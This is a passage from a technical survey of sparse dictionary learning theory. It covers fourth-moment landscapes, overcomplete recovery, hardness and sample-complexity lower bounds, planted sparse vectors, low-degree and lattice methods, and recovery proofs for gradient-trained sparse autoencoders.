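The sum Σqᵢ⁴ reaches its maximum of 1 when q is a column, so the columns are the maxima as long as s₄ exceeds 3s₂². For Bernoulli-Gaussian codes, s₄ − 3s₂² is 3θ(1 − θ), which is positive for every θ below 1. If the nonzeros are ±1, it is θ − 3θ², so the method works only for θ below 1/3. If they are uniform on a symmetric interval, it turns negative above θ = 0.6, and the columns become minima. Sun and colleagues saw this kind of reversal in their plots.

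The algorithm computes the gradient at the current W and replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix to that gradient, which takes one singular value decomposition. In two dimensions, if W is off by an angle φ and there are unlimited Bernoulli-Gaussian samples, the next angle φ′ satisfies

tan φ′ = (θ sin φ + (1 − θ) sin³φ)/(θ cos φ + (1 − θ) cos³φ).

With θ = 0.1 and a starting angle of 30 degrees, the angles after the first four steps are 13.6, 2.2, 0.22 and 0.022 degrees. Each step eventually multiplies the error by θ, so sparser codes converge faster. If the starting angle is exactly 45 degrees, it never changes.

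Zhai and colleagues prove that, with nearly the smallest possible number of samples, the global maxima lie very close to the true dictionary. They also prove that the algorithm converges when it starts near one of these maxima, but they do not prove that it reaches one from a random start in any dimension. Novikov and White also point out this gap.

### Overcomplete dictionaries

When m exceeds n, no q makes qᵀY a row of X, so *Analysis of the Optimization Landscapes for Overcomplete Representation Learning* (Qu, Zhai and colleagues, 2019) searches for columns of A directly, by maximizing the average of ⟨q, y⟩⁴ over the unit sphere. The sum-of-squares approach uses the same fourth moment, but there, noise from columns that occur together made local search unreliable. The paper makes two assumptions under which this noise is constant.

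The codes are Bernoulli-Gaussian, and A is a unit-norm tight frame, so its columns have length one and AAᵀ = (m/n)I. Let vᵢ = ⟨aᵢ, q⟩. For these codes, the fourth moment is, as before, a positive multiple of Σvᵢ⁴ plus a multiple of ‖v‖⁴. Because ‖v‖² = m/n for every unit vector q, the second term is constant on the sphere, and maximizing the fourth moment is the same as maximizing Σvᵢ⁴.

Whether the maxima of Σvᵢ⁴ are columns depends on the angles between the columns. For example, three columns in the plane, along lines 60 degrees apart, form a tight frame with m = 3 and n = 2. In this case Σvᵢ⁴ is 9/8 for every q, so no method that uses only this objective can find the columns.

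By contrast, the landscape is benign for the four columns (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1) in three dimensions, each divided by √3, even though their pairwise inner products are −1/3. The function has eight maxima of height 28/27, which are exactly the columns and their negatives, twelve saddles of height 8/9 and six minima of height 4/9.

The theorem needs much smaller inner products. Let ρ = μ/√n be the largest one in absolute value. (Qu and colleagues write μ for ρ and K for m/n.) For ρ < 1/40, θ between 1/m and 1/3, and enough samples, they split the sphere according to the size of Σvᵢ⁴, with a constant ξ > 64 that sets the boundary. Where the sum is small, far from the columns, the surface has a direction of improving curvature at every point, provided that

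m/n ≤ 3/(1 + 6ρ + 6ξ^(3/5)ρ^(2/5)).

Where the sum is large, every critical point either has such a direction or has an inner product of at least 1 − 5ξ^(−3/2) with a signed column. For ξ near 64, the angle between the point and that column is then at most about 8 degrees. This part of the theorem allows m/n up to ξ^(3/2)/8, or about 64 for the same ξ. Together, the two parts show that the objective has no bad local maxima anywhere on the sphere, which Qu and colleagues describe as the first global result of its kind for overcomplete dictionaries.

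### Where the limit of three comes from

The bound on m/n has a short explanation. Consider minimizing −¼Σvᵢ⁴, so that negative curvature is what allows escape. In a unit direction d perpendicular to q, the curvature is

−3Σvᵢ²⟨aᵢ, d⟩² + Σvᵢ⁴.

Let aⱼ be the column with the largest |vⱼ|, and consider moving toward it. If we ignore the small part of aⱼ that lies along q, the first term is at most −3vⱼ². The second is at most vⱼ²Σvᵢ² = vⱼ² · m/n. Their sum is at most vⱼ²(m/n − 3), which is negative whenever m/n is below 3.

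This estimate is pessimistic at most points. For a random q and a dictionary with typical inner products of about 1/√n, Σvᵢ⁴ is about 3m/n², and the columns other than aⱼ cancel it by contributing about −3m/n² to the first term. The curvature is then about −3vⱼ² whatever the ratio m/n. The limit therefore matters only for unusual q, but a proof about the entire sphere has to include them. Practically every random start lies in the part of the sphere with small Σvᵢ⁴, so the more generous limit for the other part does not help a method that starts at random.

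For finite n, the condition is far stricter than m < 3n. With ξ = 64, the theorem covers m = 2n only if ρ is below about 0.000004. No dictionary with m = 2n can have ρ much below 0.7/√n, so n must exceed about 30 billion. The theorem also requires on the order of θ(m/n)⁴n⁶ samples, up to a logarithmic factor. For n = 64, m = 192 and θ = 0.1, that is more than 500 billion samples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

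Simulations suggest that the method works under much weaker conditions than the proof requires. Qu and colleagues counted a run as successful if the result had an inner product above 0.95 with some column. With θ = 0.1 and no sampling error, descent from random starts succeeded up to about m = n². With m = 3n and 50,000 samples, it succeeded for θ up to about 0.3, and this limit did not fall as n grew. For m between 3n and n², they suggest that either descent from a random start avoids bad local optima or none exist, and they lean toward the second explanation.

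### What the overcomplete theorem leaves open

Even where the theorem applies, it describes only the critical points and does not bound how long descent takes. A method that escapes saddles will eventually reach a good optimum, but proving that it does so in polynomial time would require bounds on the gradient and curvature at every point, as in the result for square dictionaries.

The guaranteed accuracy is also only a constant, although the true optima are probably much closer to the columns. For a random dictionary with n = 10,000 and m = 20,000, a first-order calculation assuming unlimited samples puts the optimum about 0.0005 from the column, while the guaranteed 8 degrees corresponds to a distance of 0.14.

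Random dictionaries can be far from satisfying the tight-frame condition. At m = 2n, the eigenvalues of AAᵀ vary widely, as in the SPORADIC example, whereas those of a tight frame all equal 2. Qu and colleagues describe random dictionaries as approximately tight, but in their simulations they made the dictionaries tight by alternately whitening the matrix and rescaling its columns. Whitening the samples makes the frame tight for any dictionary, but it leaves the columns with unequal lengths, and Qu and colleagues could not rule out bad local optima on the whole sphere in that case.

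For convolutional dictionaries, whose columns are all the circular shifts of a few filters, the algorithm avoids this problem by starting at a whitened sample instead of a random point. Such a sample combines only a few columns, so its inner products with the columns are uneven enough to place it in the part of the sphere where the landscape is provably good. The proof also shows that descent never leaves this region. For typical filters this requires θ below order m^(−2/3), which means k below order m^(1/3). With m = 20,000 and a constant of 1, k could be at most 27. A random start allows denser codes in simulations, but the proof covers only the start at a whitened sample.

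Each run finds a single column. In the simulations, on the order of m log m random starts were enough to find all the columns, but Qu and colleagues leave open how to recover an overcomplete dictionary in one run. Sparse autoencoders learn all their columns together, but their training loss has spurious minima, which *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) analyses.

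## Limits on what efficient algorithms can recover

Every guarantee so far requires k to be below some maximum and p above some minimum, but these limits may come from the proof or the algorithm rather than from the problem. For example, ER-SpUD fails once k is well above √n, while later methods recover square dictionaries with k proportional to n. A limit on the problem itself must hold for every algorithm, or at least every fast one. Complexity theory, information theory and the study of restricted classes of algorithms all provide such limits, but these limits differ in how much they imply about random sparse codes.

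### Worst-case hardness

*On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* (Tillmann, 2014) proves that finding the factorization Y = AX with the fewest nonzeros in X is NP-hard, even when A is square. A polynomial-time algorithm that did this for every Y would therefore imply P = NP, which hardly anyone believes.

The proof starts from max cut, the problem of splitting the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. An older result shows how to convert a graph into a matrix M of zeros and ones such that the invertible matrix B that gives BM the fewest nonzeros also gives the best split. Tillmann uses M as the data matrix Y. If Y = AX with A square and invertible, then X = A⁻¹M, so the dictionary A that makes X sparsest gives the best B, which is A⁻¹. The minimum number of nonzeros is also hard to approximate. No polynomial-time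 algorithm can always come within a factor of 2^((log n)^(1−ε)) of it, for any ε > 0, unless every problem in NP has a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm.

*Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation* (2015) proves that minimizing the squared reconstruction error at a fixed sparsity is NP-hard, even when the dictionary has two columns and each code has one nonzero entry. This case amounts to fitting two lines through the origin to a set of points. The proof is a reduction from densest cut, a problem about cutting graphs.

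These hardness results have little bearing on the recovery theorems. If the points lie exactly on two lines, dividing each by its length reveals the lines, as in the toy dictionary, so the hard cases must be sets of points that no two lines fit exactly. Similarly, Tillmann's matrices encode graphs, and nothing suggests that they resemble AX for a random sparse X. When X is random and sparse enough, ER-SpUD minimizes the number of nonzeros in BY in polynomial time. The problem is therefore easy for nearly all matrices drawn from the model, even though it is hard for some matrices. NP-hardness still rules out a fast algorithm that works for every data set, which is why the theorems need assumptions about the codes.

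### Limits from the number of samples

Two simple counts give lower bounds on the number of samples p. First, every column must occur in some sample, which takes roughly (m/k) log m samples. Second, the samples must supply at least as many numbers as there are unknowns. The m unit columns have m(n − 1) free parameters, and each sample supplies n numbers but adds k unknown coefficients, so p(n − k) must be at least m(n − 1). Otherwise, a continuous family of dictionaries fits the data, even if all the supports are known. With n = 10,000, m = 20,000 and k = 10, both bounds are about 20,000. At k = 200, the first falls to about 1,000 and the second rises slightly to 20,400.

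The table compares the second count to the sample sizes in the theorems for the same n and m, with k = 10, leaving out constants and logarithms. Not all of the theorems apply at this size, so the table compares only the formulas.

| Method | Order of p | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, by counting unknowns | m | 20,000 |
| Starting estimate from reweighted samples | mk | 200,000 |
| NOODL, per round | mk² | 2 million |
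| Clustering with groups of three samples | m²/k² | 4 million |
| Alternating minimization with reused samples | m² | 400 million |
| Fourth-moment landscape for tight frames | θ(m/n)⁴n⁶ | 8 × 10²¹ |

For square dictionaries, the version of ER-SpUD that uses all pairs of samples closes this gap, since it succeeds with order n log n samples. In the overcomplete case, the clustering method of Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli comes close with order m log m samples, but gives only a rough estimate of the dictionary.

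Noise adds a further requirement. *On the Minimax Risk of Dictionary Learning* (Jung, Eldar and Görtz, 2015) studies samples y = Ax + noise, where the noise has variance σ² in each coordinate. It analyzes the minimax risk, which is the smallest worst-case error any estimator can achieve, even with unlimited computing time. Error here is the average squared distance between the estimated and true dictionaries, summed over all columns.

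Jung and colleagues pick a finite set of dictionaries that are close together but distinct. An accurate estimator could tell which of them produced the samples. Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, limits how often any procedure can identify the right one, given how much information the samples carry about the choice. To bound that information, they suppose that the codes are known too, which can only make the task easier and turns dictionary learning into ordinary regression.

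The size of the bound follows from the regression problem. Suppose the nonzero coefficients have variance 1. Column aᵢ occurs in about pk/m samples, so its squared error is about nσ²m/(pk). Let SNR be the ratio of signal to noise energy in a sample, which is about k/(nσ²) for a dictionary with RIP. Summing over m columns gives a total squared error of order

m²/(p · SNR).

Therefore, p must grow faster than m² for the total error to vanish at a fixed SNR. Jung and colleagues compare this with a clustering method that needs order m² log m samples and a guarantee for ℓ1-penalized reconstruction that needs order m³n. They conclude that clustering is close to optimal for very sparse codes.

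The agreement is weaker than it looks because the two m² factors have different causes. The m² in the bound comes from adding up the errors of all m columns. For an error of ε in a typical column, the bound requires only about m/(ε² · SNR) samples, which is 2 million for m = 20,000, ε = 0.1 and an SNR of 1. The m² in the clustering theorem for groups of three arises because the algorithm needs enough common neighbours of three samples, even without noise.

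Without noise, the SNR is infinite and the bound is zero, so it doesn't limit the many theorems for noiseless data. When the SNR is below order 1/n, Jung and colleagues give a stronger bound for Gaussian coefficients, of order m²/(p · n · SNR²), assuming only that the supports are known. They also show that the order m²/(p · SNR) is attainable at low SNR if A is square and within 1/(10√k) of the identity matrix in total distance, and the codes' nonzeros are ±1. In that case, it is enough to round each sample to get its code and then average the samples that use each column. Knowing that A is near the identity amounts to having a good starting point.

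*Multi-Dictionary Learning for Low Rank Sparse Coding* (2025) applies Fano's inequality to dictionary learning under a rank constraint. Bounds from Fano's inequality hold even for algorithms with unlimited running time, so they cannot show that fast algorithms need more samples than slow ones.

### One sparse row among random ones

The planted sparse vector problem is a simpler setting in which to study whether fast algorithms need more samples than slow ones. An n-dimensional subspace of p-dimensional space is spanned by n − 1 random Gaussian vectors and one vector v, in which only a fraction θ of the entries are nonzero. The task is to find v given any basis of the subspace.

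Spielman, Wang and Wright introduced this problem as a step in learning square dictionaries. The row space of Y is an n-dimensional subspace that contains the n sparse rows of X, and replacing all but one of those rows with Gaussian vectors gives the planted problem. The columns of the n × p basis matrix can also be read as p samples. Each sample is Gaussian in every direction except a hidden direction u, along which its component is an entry of v.

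Mao and Wein (2021), in *Optimal Spectral Recovery of a Planted Vector in a Subspace*, found the conditions under which a simple spectral method works, building on the method of Hopkins and colleagues. Scale the data so that the entries of the samples have variance about 1, and compute

M = average of (‖y‖² − n + 1)yyᵀ − 3I.

Samples longer than average get positive weight, and shorter ones get negative weight. If v has Bernoulli-Gaussian entries, a nonzero entry adds about 1/θ to a sample's squared length, which otherwise varies by about √(2n), or about 141 when n = 10,000. If θ = 0.001, the addition of 1,000 is easy to see, and one can pick out the long samples. If θ = 0.1, the addition is 10, which is too small to detect in any one sample but adds up over many.

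M has an eigenvalue of about 3/θ − 3 in the direction u, or about 27 for θ = 0.1. Sampling error contributes eigenvalues of about n/√p in other directions, or about 3 for p = 10 million. The leading eigenvector is therefore close to u, and its inner products with the samples give v. The eigenvalue along u exceeds the sampling error when nθ is well below √p, so the method needs p above n²θ², up to logarithmic factors, and also well above n.

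The table compares this with other methods for n = 10,000 and θ = 0.1, without constants and logarithms.

| Method | Condition | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Minimizing the ratio of ℓ1 to ℓ2 norm, with no known fast algorithm | p above n | 10,000 |
| Linear programming | θ below 1/√n, or 0.01 | not covered |
| Nonconvex alternating directions | p above n⁴ | 10¹⁶ |
| Sum-of-squares | p above n²θ | 10 million |
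| Spectral method, original analysis | p above n² | 100 million |
| Spectral method, Mao and Wein's analysis | p above n²θ² | 1 million |

The original spectral method runs in time nearly proportional to the input size, np, far faster than the sum-of-squares semidefinite program. Mao and Wein's sharper analysis shows that the method also needs fewer samples than the sum-of-squares guarantee requires.

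That leaves a gap between 10,000 and 1 million samples in which the data determine v but no known fast method finds it for Gaussian coefficients. The gap closes when θ is at most 1/√n, because n²θ² is then at most n. For a square dictionary, this threshold corresponds to k = √n, the sparsity at which ER-SpUD stops working. In the planted problem, however, denser vectors can still be recovered, but this requires more samples, on the order of k².

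If the nonzeros are ±1, the signal is 1/θ − 3, which vanishes at θ = ⅓, where fourth-power maximization also fails for such codes. According to Mao and Wein, later work solves that case with sixth moments but requires p above order n³.

### The low-degree method

To argue that no fast algorithm can close the gap, Mao and Wein use low-degree polynomials. They first consider the easier task of detection, which is to decide whether the samples contain a planted vector or are pure Gaussian noise. A test computes some number f from the data that should be large in the planted case and near zero otherwise. The low-degree method allows only tests that are polynomials of degree at most D in the entries of the data, and measures the best of them by the advantage

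max over f of (average of f on planted data)/√(average of f² on pure noise).

For example, suppose the data are p numbers with variance 1 and a common mean. The mean is zero in the pure-noise case, and +a or −a with equal probability in the planted case. The sum of the numbers averages zero in both cases, so polynomials of degree 1 do not help. The degree-2 polynomial f = (sum)² − p averages p²a² on planted data, while the square root of the average of f² on pure noise is √2·p. The ratio of these two quantities is pa²/√2. For a = 0.1, it is 0.35 with 50 numbers, which is too small to be useful, and about 7 with 1,000.

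*Computational lower bounds in latent models* (Even, Giraud and Verzelen, 2025) describes the usual correspondence between degree and running time, in which degree D represents algorithms that take time roughly n^D. Polynomials of degree order log p also cover most spectral methods, because the largest eigenvalue of a matrix dominates the trace of its high powers. If the advantage stays bounded for degrees somewhat above log p, researchers therefore take this as evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm succeeds.

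Mao and Wein proved that the advantage is at most 2 whenever nθ exceeds √p by a large enough power of log p, for any degree up to a fixed power of log p. This matches the condition under which the spectral method succeeds. They also showed that an accurate estimate of v would solve the detection problem, because the ratio of the estimate's ℓ1 norm to its ℓ2 norm is about √(2p/π) for a Gaussian vector and about √θ times that for a planted one. So if detection is hard, recovery is too. But they did not prove directly that low-degree polynomials fail to recover v.

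The theorem about polynomials is unconditional, but extending it to all fast algorithms is a conjecture. The main evidence for the conjecture is that in many problems, such as finding a planted clique in a random graph, low-degree polynomials fail in the same parameter range as every known fast algorithm. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) surveys the method and discusses how strongly its lower bounds suggest inherent hardness.

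### Lattice algorithms and the role of noise

An algorithm that does not resemble a low-degree polynomial solves one version of the planted problem far below the threshold. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives a method that recovers both v and u from n + 1 samples when the entries of v are exact integer multiples of a known number. This includes vectors with entries of 0 and ±1, up to scale. When every entry of v is ±1 and n = 10,000, the method uses 10,001 samples, while the lower bound is of order n², or 100 million, for low-degree polynomials and of order n^(3/2), or 1 million, for sum-of-squares. No method can find u exactly from n − 1 samples.

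The method uses the fact that n + 1 vectors in n dimensions are always linearly dependent. Take n = 2 and the samples

(0.2, 1.1), (0.44, −1.58) and (−1.08, 2.06).

The first sample plus twice the second plus the third is zero. Let vᵢ be the inner product of the i-th sample with the unknown u. Then v₁ + 2v₂ + v₃ = 0, which no longer contains u explicitly. If each entry of v is ±1, the only solutions are (1, −1, 1) and its negative. Solving ⟨y, u⟩ = 1 for the first sample and ⟨y, u⟩ = −1 for the second then gives u = (0.6, 0.8).

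Trying all 2^(n+1) sign patterns is infeasible for large n, so Zadik and colleagues use the Lenstra-Lenstra-Lovász algorithm (LLL), which finds a short vector in a lattice, the set of all integer combinations of some given vectors. They build a lattice in which an integer vector is short only if it satisfies the equation almost exactly. LLL may return a vector that is longer than the shortest one by an exponential factor, but the coefficients of the equation have so many digits that every wrong answer is even longer. The proof keeps about n⁴ log² n binary digits of each coefficient, or around 10¹⁸ digits per coefficient at n = 10,000. The method is therefore impractical at this size, even though its running time is polynomial.

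The method also depends on v being exactly discrete, so it does not apply to Bernoulli-Gaussian vectors. If the entries of v have small errors, the equation holds only approximately, and a huge number of sign patterns satisfy it about equally well. Even errors that shrink like a power of 1/n break the method. In a closely related problem, finding the hidden direction with noise of that size is provably hard if certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers assume.

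Samuel Hopkins's low-degree conjecture, which formalizes the reasoning above, already excluded such exceptions. It covers symmetric problems in which some noise affects every part of the data independently of the signal. The planted problem has a lot of Gaussian noise, but none along u. Mao and Wein originally proved their lower bound for entries of 0 and ±1 too, but after the lattice algorithms appeared they kept only the Gaussian version. They still expect their threshold to be the true one for that version and for discrete entries with a small constant amount of noise added.

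More recent work has weakened the evidence further. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) reports that researchers found counterexamples to the low-degree conjecture in 2025, though the low-degree method remains valuable for predicting where problems become hard. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (2026) shows that the method's prediction is also wrong for robust subspace recovery.

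### Lower bounds for dictionary learning itself

The lower bound for the planted problem does not apply to dictionary recovery. A dictionary algorithm can rely on every row of X being sparse, whereas in the planted problem all but one are Gaussian. It also has n sparse rows to find, and finding any one of them is a useful first step. The planted threshold may still indicate how many samples dictionary recovery needs, since at constant θ it is of order n², the same order that Schramm and Steurer suspect is enough for their spectral algorithm.

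The closest lower bounds are for independent component analysis (ICA). With a square mixing matrix, ICA is the same as learning a complete dictionary whose code entries are independent but need not be sparse. *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis* (2023) uses low-degree polynomials to derive computational limits for ICA. Vempala and Xiao (2014), in *Max vs Min*, claimed a polynomial-time algorithm for ICA with a number of samples nearly linear in n. Where their assumptions hold, this would leave little room for a gap between the number of samples efficient algorithms need and the number any algorithm needs. For codes with k up to order √n, ER-SpUD with all pairs of samples already leaves practically no gap.

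Nobody seems to have published a computational lower bound for overcomplete dictionaries, even against low-degree polynomials, so it is unclear which sample requirements in the overcomplete theorems are inherent. At n = 10,000, m = 20,000 and k = 1,000, the leading terms in SPORADIC's theorem come to about 400 million samples, while counting unknowns gives a requirement of only about 22,000. A faster or more sample-efficient algorithm might need any number in between.

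## Gradient-trained autoencoders with recovery proofs

The known lower bounds are too weak to rule out training an autoencoder by gradient descent, the method AI researchers use. The neurally plausible rule from the 2015 paper by Arora, Ge and colleagues is similar, but it follows a hand-designed update rather than the gradient of a network's loss, and it needs an initial estimate close to A.

### The gradient near the true dictionary

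In *Sparse Coding and Autoencoders*, Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017) asked whether gradient descent on an ordinary autoencoder can find A. Their network has one hidden layer of m ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. They prove that this layer can identify the support of each code if the dictionary is incoherent and the number of nonzeros in each code grows as a power of m.

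The bias, the offset added before the activation, makes this possible. Suppose the encoder already holds the true columns and all nonzero coefficients equal 1. The unit for an active column then receives at least 1 − (k − 1)μ/√n, and the unit for an inactive column at most kμ/√n. With n = 10,000, μ = 7 and k = 5, these bounds are 0.72 and 0.35, so any bias between −0.35 and −0.72 switches off the units for inactive columns and keeps the others on. A suitable bias exists whenever k < ½(1 + √n/μ), which is also the limit for ℓ1 minimization with a known dictionary.

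Their main theorem shows that, for large m, the expected gradient of the squared reconstruction error is negligible at every point in a small neighbourhood of A. According to *A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021), which describes the result, no earlier theory had connected the stationary points of an autoencoder's squared loss to the true dictionary. But a negligible gradient throughout the neighbourhood does not show that gradient descent moves toward A, and the theorem does not explain how descent would reach the neighbourhood.

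In *On the Dynamics of Gradient Descent for Autoencoders* (2019), Nguyen, Wong and Hegde proved that gradient descent on a shallow autoencoder with shared encoder and decoder weights recovers the dictionary, given a suitable starting point and hyperparameters. The proof covers several data models, including sparse codes with nonnegative values.

### Random codes replaced by a random dictionary

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove recovery from random initial weights. (Their d, n, s, N and p are the n, m, k, p and q used here.) They call the theorem the first recovery guarantee for training a sparse autoencoder, although the 2019 result already covered a closely related network.

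Chen and colleagues draw the dictionary at random, with independent standard Gaussian entries, and allow any fixed collection of codes that satisfies a few counting conditions. Most theorems so far do the reverse, allowing any dictionary of a certain kind and drawing the codes at random. The Gaussian columns have length about √n instead of 1, which is only a change of scale. The codes are nonnegative, because Chen and colleagues expect the opposite of a concept's direction to mean something unrelated or contradictory. Each code has length one and at most k nonzeros, where k stays constant as m grows.

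Two columns may not occur together too often. Among the samples that contain a given column, the share that also contains any other given column must be much smaller than 1/√m. For m = 100,000 this is 0.3%, while uniformly random supports with k = 3 give about 0.002%, so moderate correlations are allowed. The condition also requires many samples, because a column that occurs in √m samples or fewer violates it as soon as one of them contains a second column. The number of samples p must therefore be well above m^(3/2)/k, which is about 10 million for m = 100,000 and k = 3.

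The 2025 preprint of *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* proves that these conditions nearly determine the dictionary, even if its columns are only incoherent, not Gaussian. Any other dictionary that fits the same data under the same conditions must either approximately match A or split some of A's columns into groups that each combine back into the original column. This is weaker than uniqueness up to order and scale, but it does not require knowing m.

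### How one neuron finds a column

The network in the theorem has M hidden neurons, each with a weight vector w of length one that serves as both encoder and decoder. All neurons share one fixed bias b < 0. The decoder multiplies each neuron's output by a common scale, which the analysis takes to zero. The reconstruction then almost vanishes, and the only part of the loss that still depends on w rewards each neuron separately for large values of

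Σ ⟨w, y⟩ · max(⟨w, y⟩ + b, 0),

where the sum runs over all samples. Like the average of ⟨q, y⟩⁴, this favours directions in which the data occasionally take very large values.

A gradient step adds to w a multiple of

Σ (2⟨w, y⟩ + b) y,

summed over the samples on which the neuron fires, meaning those with ⟨w, y⟩ > −b. The algorithm then rescales w to length one. (The theorem uses a smooth approximation of this rule.) Each neuron thus moves toward a weighted average of the samples that activate it.

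Suppose m = 1,000, k = 3, every nonzero coefficient is 1/√3, and b = −3. For a random w, the inner product with a sample is roughly a standard Gaussian, so the neuron fires on about 0.13% of samples. Suppose instead that w starts with an inner product of 4 with a₁, where a typical value is 1. Samples that contain a₁ have an average inner product of 4/√3, or about 2.3, with w, and the neuron fires on 20% of them. Only 0.3% of all samples contain a₁, but 31% of the samples that activate the neuron contain it. Each of the other columns appears in a much smaller share of the activating samples, so the update turns w toward a₁.

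The effect then reinforces itself. Once the inner product with a₁ reaches 10, the neuron fires on nearly every sample that contains a₁, and these samples make up 69% of its activations.

For this to work, the bias has to be negative, but not too negative. With b = 0, the neuron fires on half the samples, and only 0.6% of those contain a₁, so the other columns swamp the signal. With b = −6, the neuron initially fires on only about one sample in 100 million, so it has almost no samples to learn from.

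The firing frequency also affects how fast w turns. Samples without a₁ activate the neuron only when they already point somewhat along w, so their sum pulls w back toward its current direction. Let α be the cosine between w and a₁, let q be the frequency with which a random neuron fires, and let f be the frequency of the column. Ignoring noise and logarithmic factors, the proof's recursion is

1/α(new) = 1 + (q/(fn)) · 1/α(old).

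For n = 10,000, f = 0.00003 and q = 0.0005, the factor q/(fn) is about 0.0017. A neuron that starts at α = 0.01 reaches about 0.86 after one step and 0.998 after two. Recovery in a constant number of steps is therefore plausible if some neuron has a good enough start.

### The theorem and the width it demands

In the theorem, a cut-off hᵢ measures the strength of each column aᵢ. Among the samples that contain aᵢ, a fraction of at least one over a power of log m must have a coefficient of hᵢ or more on it. A second quantity, h⋆, describes the coefficients of all columns together. Besides the conditions on the data and the Gaussian dictionary, the theorem requires the following, omitting small constants and logarithmic factors.

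1. Balance. Every column occurs about as often as the most frequent one, up to a power of log m, and no hᵢ is too small.
2. Bias. The value of b gives a firing frequency q of at least 1/m and at most the smallest of m^(−(1+h⋆²)/2), m^(−2h⋆²) and n^(1−ς)/m, where ς is a small positive constant.
3. Width. The number of neurons M is at least m · q^(−1/hᵢ²) for every column.
4. Step size. The learning rate is at least of order 1/(qp). It may be arbitrarily large.

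Then, with high probability, within 1/ς steps every column has a neuron whose cosine similarity with it is 1 − o(1). The theorem gives no rate for how fast the remaining error shrinks, so we cannot tell when that error falls below the usual target of 1/k.

The width condition ensures that some neuron is sufficiently aligned with aᵢ at initialization. Among M/m random neurons, the largest inner product with aᵢ is about √(2 ln(M/m)). When aᵢ occurs with coefficient hᵢ, it adds about hᵢ√(2 ln(M/m)) to that neuron's input, and the condition requires this contribution to reach the threshold −b.

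How large M must be depends on h⋆. Chen and colleagues suggest thinking of h⋆ as the variance of the nonzero coefficients, which would make it zero when they are all equal. The formal definition in the appendix gives a different answer. If all nonzero coefficients are 1/√k, both h⋆ and hᵢ equal 1/√k, and for any codes h⋆ is at least 1/√k. For k equal coefficients, the largest permitted q is then m^(−(k+1)/(2k)), unless n is below about m^((k−1)/(2k)), in which case it is smaller still. Substituting this into the width condition gives

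M > m^((k+3)/2).

The table shows what this means for m = 100,000.

| k | Width as a power of m | Number of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | m³ | 10¹⁵ |
| 5 | m⁴ | 10²⁰ |
| 10 | m^6.5 | 3 × 10³² |
| 20 | m^11.5 | 3 × 10⁵⁷ |

The width in Chen and colleagues' theorem grows polynomially in m, with an exponent that rises with k. They describe it as linear in m and exponential in k when q is fixed, but the theorem's upper limit on q falls as m grows, so q cannot stay fixed.

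One factor of m in the number of neurons may be avoidable. The proof divides the neurons into m separate groups, one per column, and picks each column's best neuron only from its own group. But any random neuron could be a good match for any column, so searching the whole network for each column would seem to reduce the requirement at k = 3 to about m² neurons. That is still 10 billion for m = 100,000.

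Uneven coefficients also help. If every column has a coefficient above ½ in a small but sufficient share of its samples, the exponent is at most 5 for any k. With equal coefficients, it is 11.5 at k = 20.

The theorem does not cover k = 1 or k = 2 with equal coefficients, although sparser codes are usually easier. A neuron chosen for one column may by chance have an inner product of up to 2√(ln m) with another column. This inner product times the coefficient 1/√k must stay below the threshold −b, which cannot exceed √(2 ln m), so k must be above 2.

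### What the simplifications remove

Taking the output scale to zero removes all interaction between neurons, which is the main reason the theorem's width is so large. In a real autoencoder, the gradient depends on the residual, the part of the sample the network has not reconstructed. Once one neuron has learned a₁, the residual no longer contains a₁, so the gradient pushes other neurons toward it only weakly. In the theorem, every neuron trains on the full sample, so thousands may converge to the same column while a column without a lucky neuron is never learned. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation of their analysis. Their experiments on width use at most about three neurons per column and still recover the dictionary.

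It also means that the network in the theorem is hardly an autoencoder. Its output scale is zero, so it reconstructs nothing. Its codes are not sparse either. Each neuron fires rarely, but there are so many that qM of them are active on each sample, which for k = 3 is at least m^(7/3). For m = 256, the theorem needs about 17 million neurons, of which some 400,000 fire on a typical sample.

The guarantee is also one-sided. Every column has a matching neuron, but the theorem doesn't determine where the other neurons end up, and at k = 3 there are about m² of those per column. The sum-of-squares guarantee also ensures that every output vector matches a column, but here a user would still have to find the correct neurons.

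The remaining simplifications probably matter less. The analysis trains only the weights, centres the data at zero and replaces ReLU with a smooth function. Fixing the bias loses little, because the proof shows that the neurons' inputs stay approximately Gaussian over the few steps analysed, so the bias determines how often each neuron fires. But the argument depends heavily on the dictionary being Gaussian. Chen and colleagues hope to extend it to incoherent dictionaries, and note that even incoherence is hard to verify on real data.

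### Tests with known dictionaries

The synthetic experiments use a version called bias adaptation, which is closer to practice. The output scale is 1, the activation is ReLU, and the algorithm adjusts each neuron's bias during training to keep its firing frequency near a target. Chen and colleagues count a column as recovered if the angle between it and some neuron is within a third of the smallest angle between any two columns.

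One experiment used m = 256 columns in 48 dimensions, k = 3, a target frequency of 1% and 2,048 neurons, about 8,000 times fewer than the theorem requires. Recovery dropped sharply as the co-occurrence rate approached 1/√256, or about 6%, as the theory predicts. However, an experiment at a single value of m cannot show that the threshold scales as 1/√m. The recovery criterion was also loose, because it required a cosine of only 0.946, which allows an angle of 19 degrees or a distance of 0.33.

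Another experiment varied the target frequency and the dimension for 128 and 65,536 columns. When n was below √m, recovery succeeded only in a narrow band of frequencies slightly above the column's own, and the band widened as n grew. Chen and colleagues call this "neuron resonance". When n was above √m, some settings outside the predicted range also worked, which does not contradict the theorem because it gives only sufficient conditions. With 384 columns in 100 dimensions, the width needed for recovery grew exponentially with k, as in the theorem, but from a much lower base.

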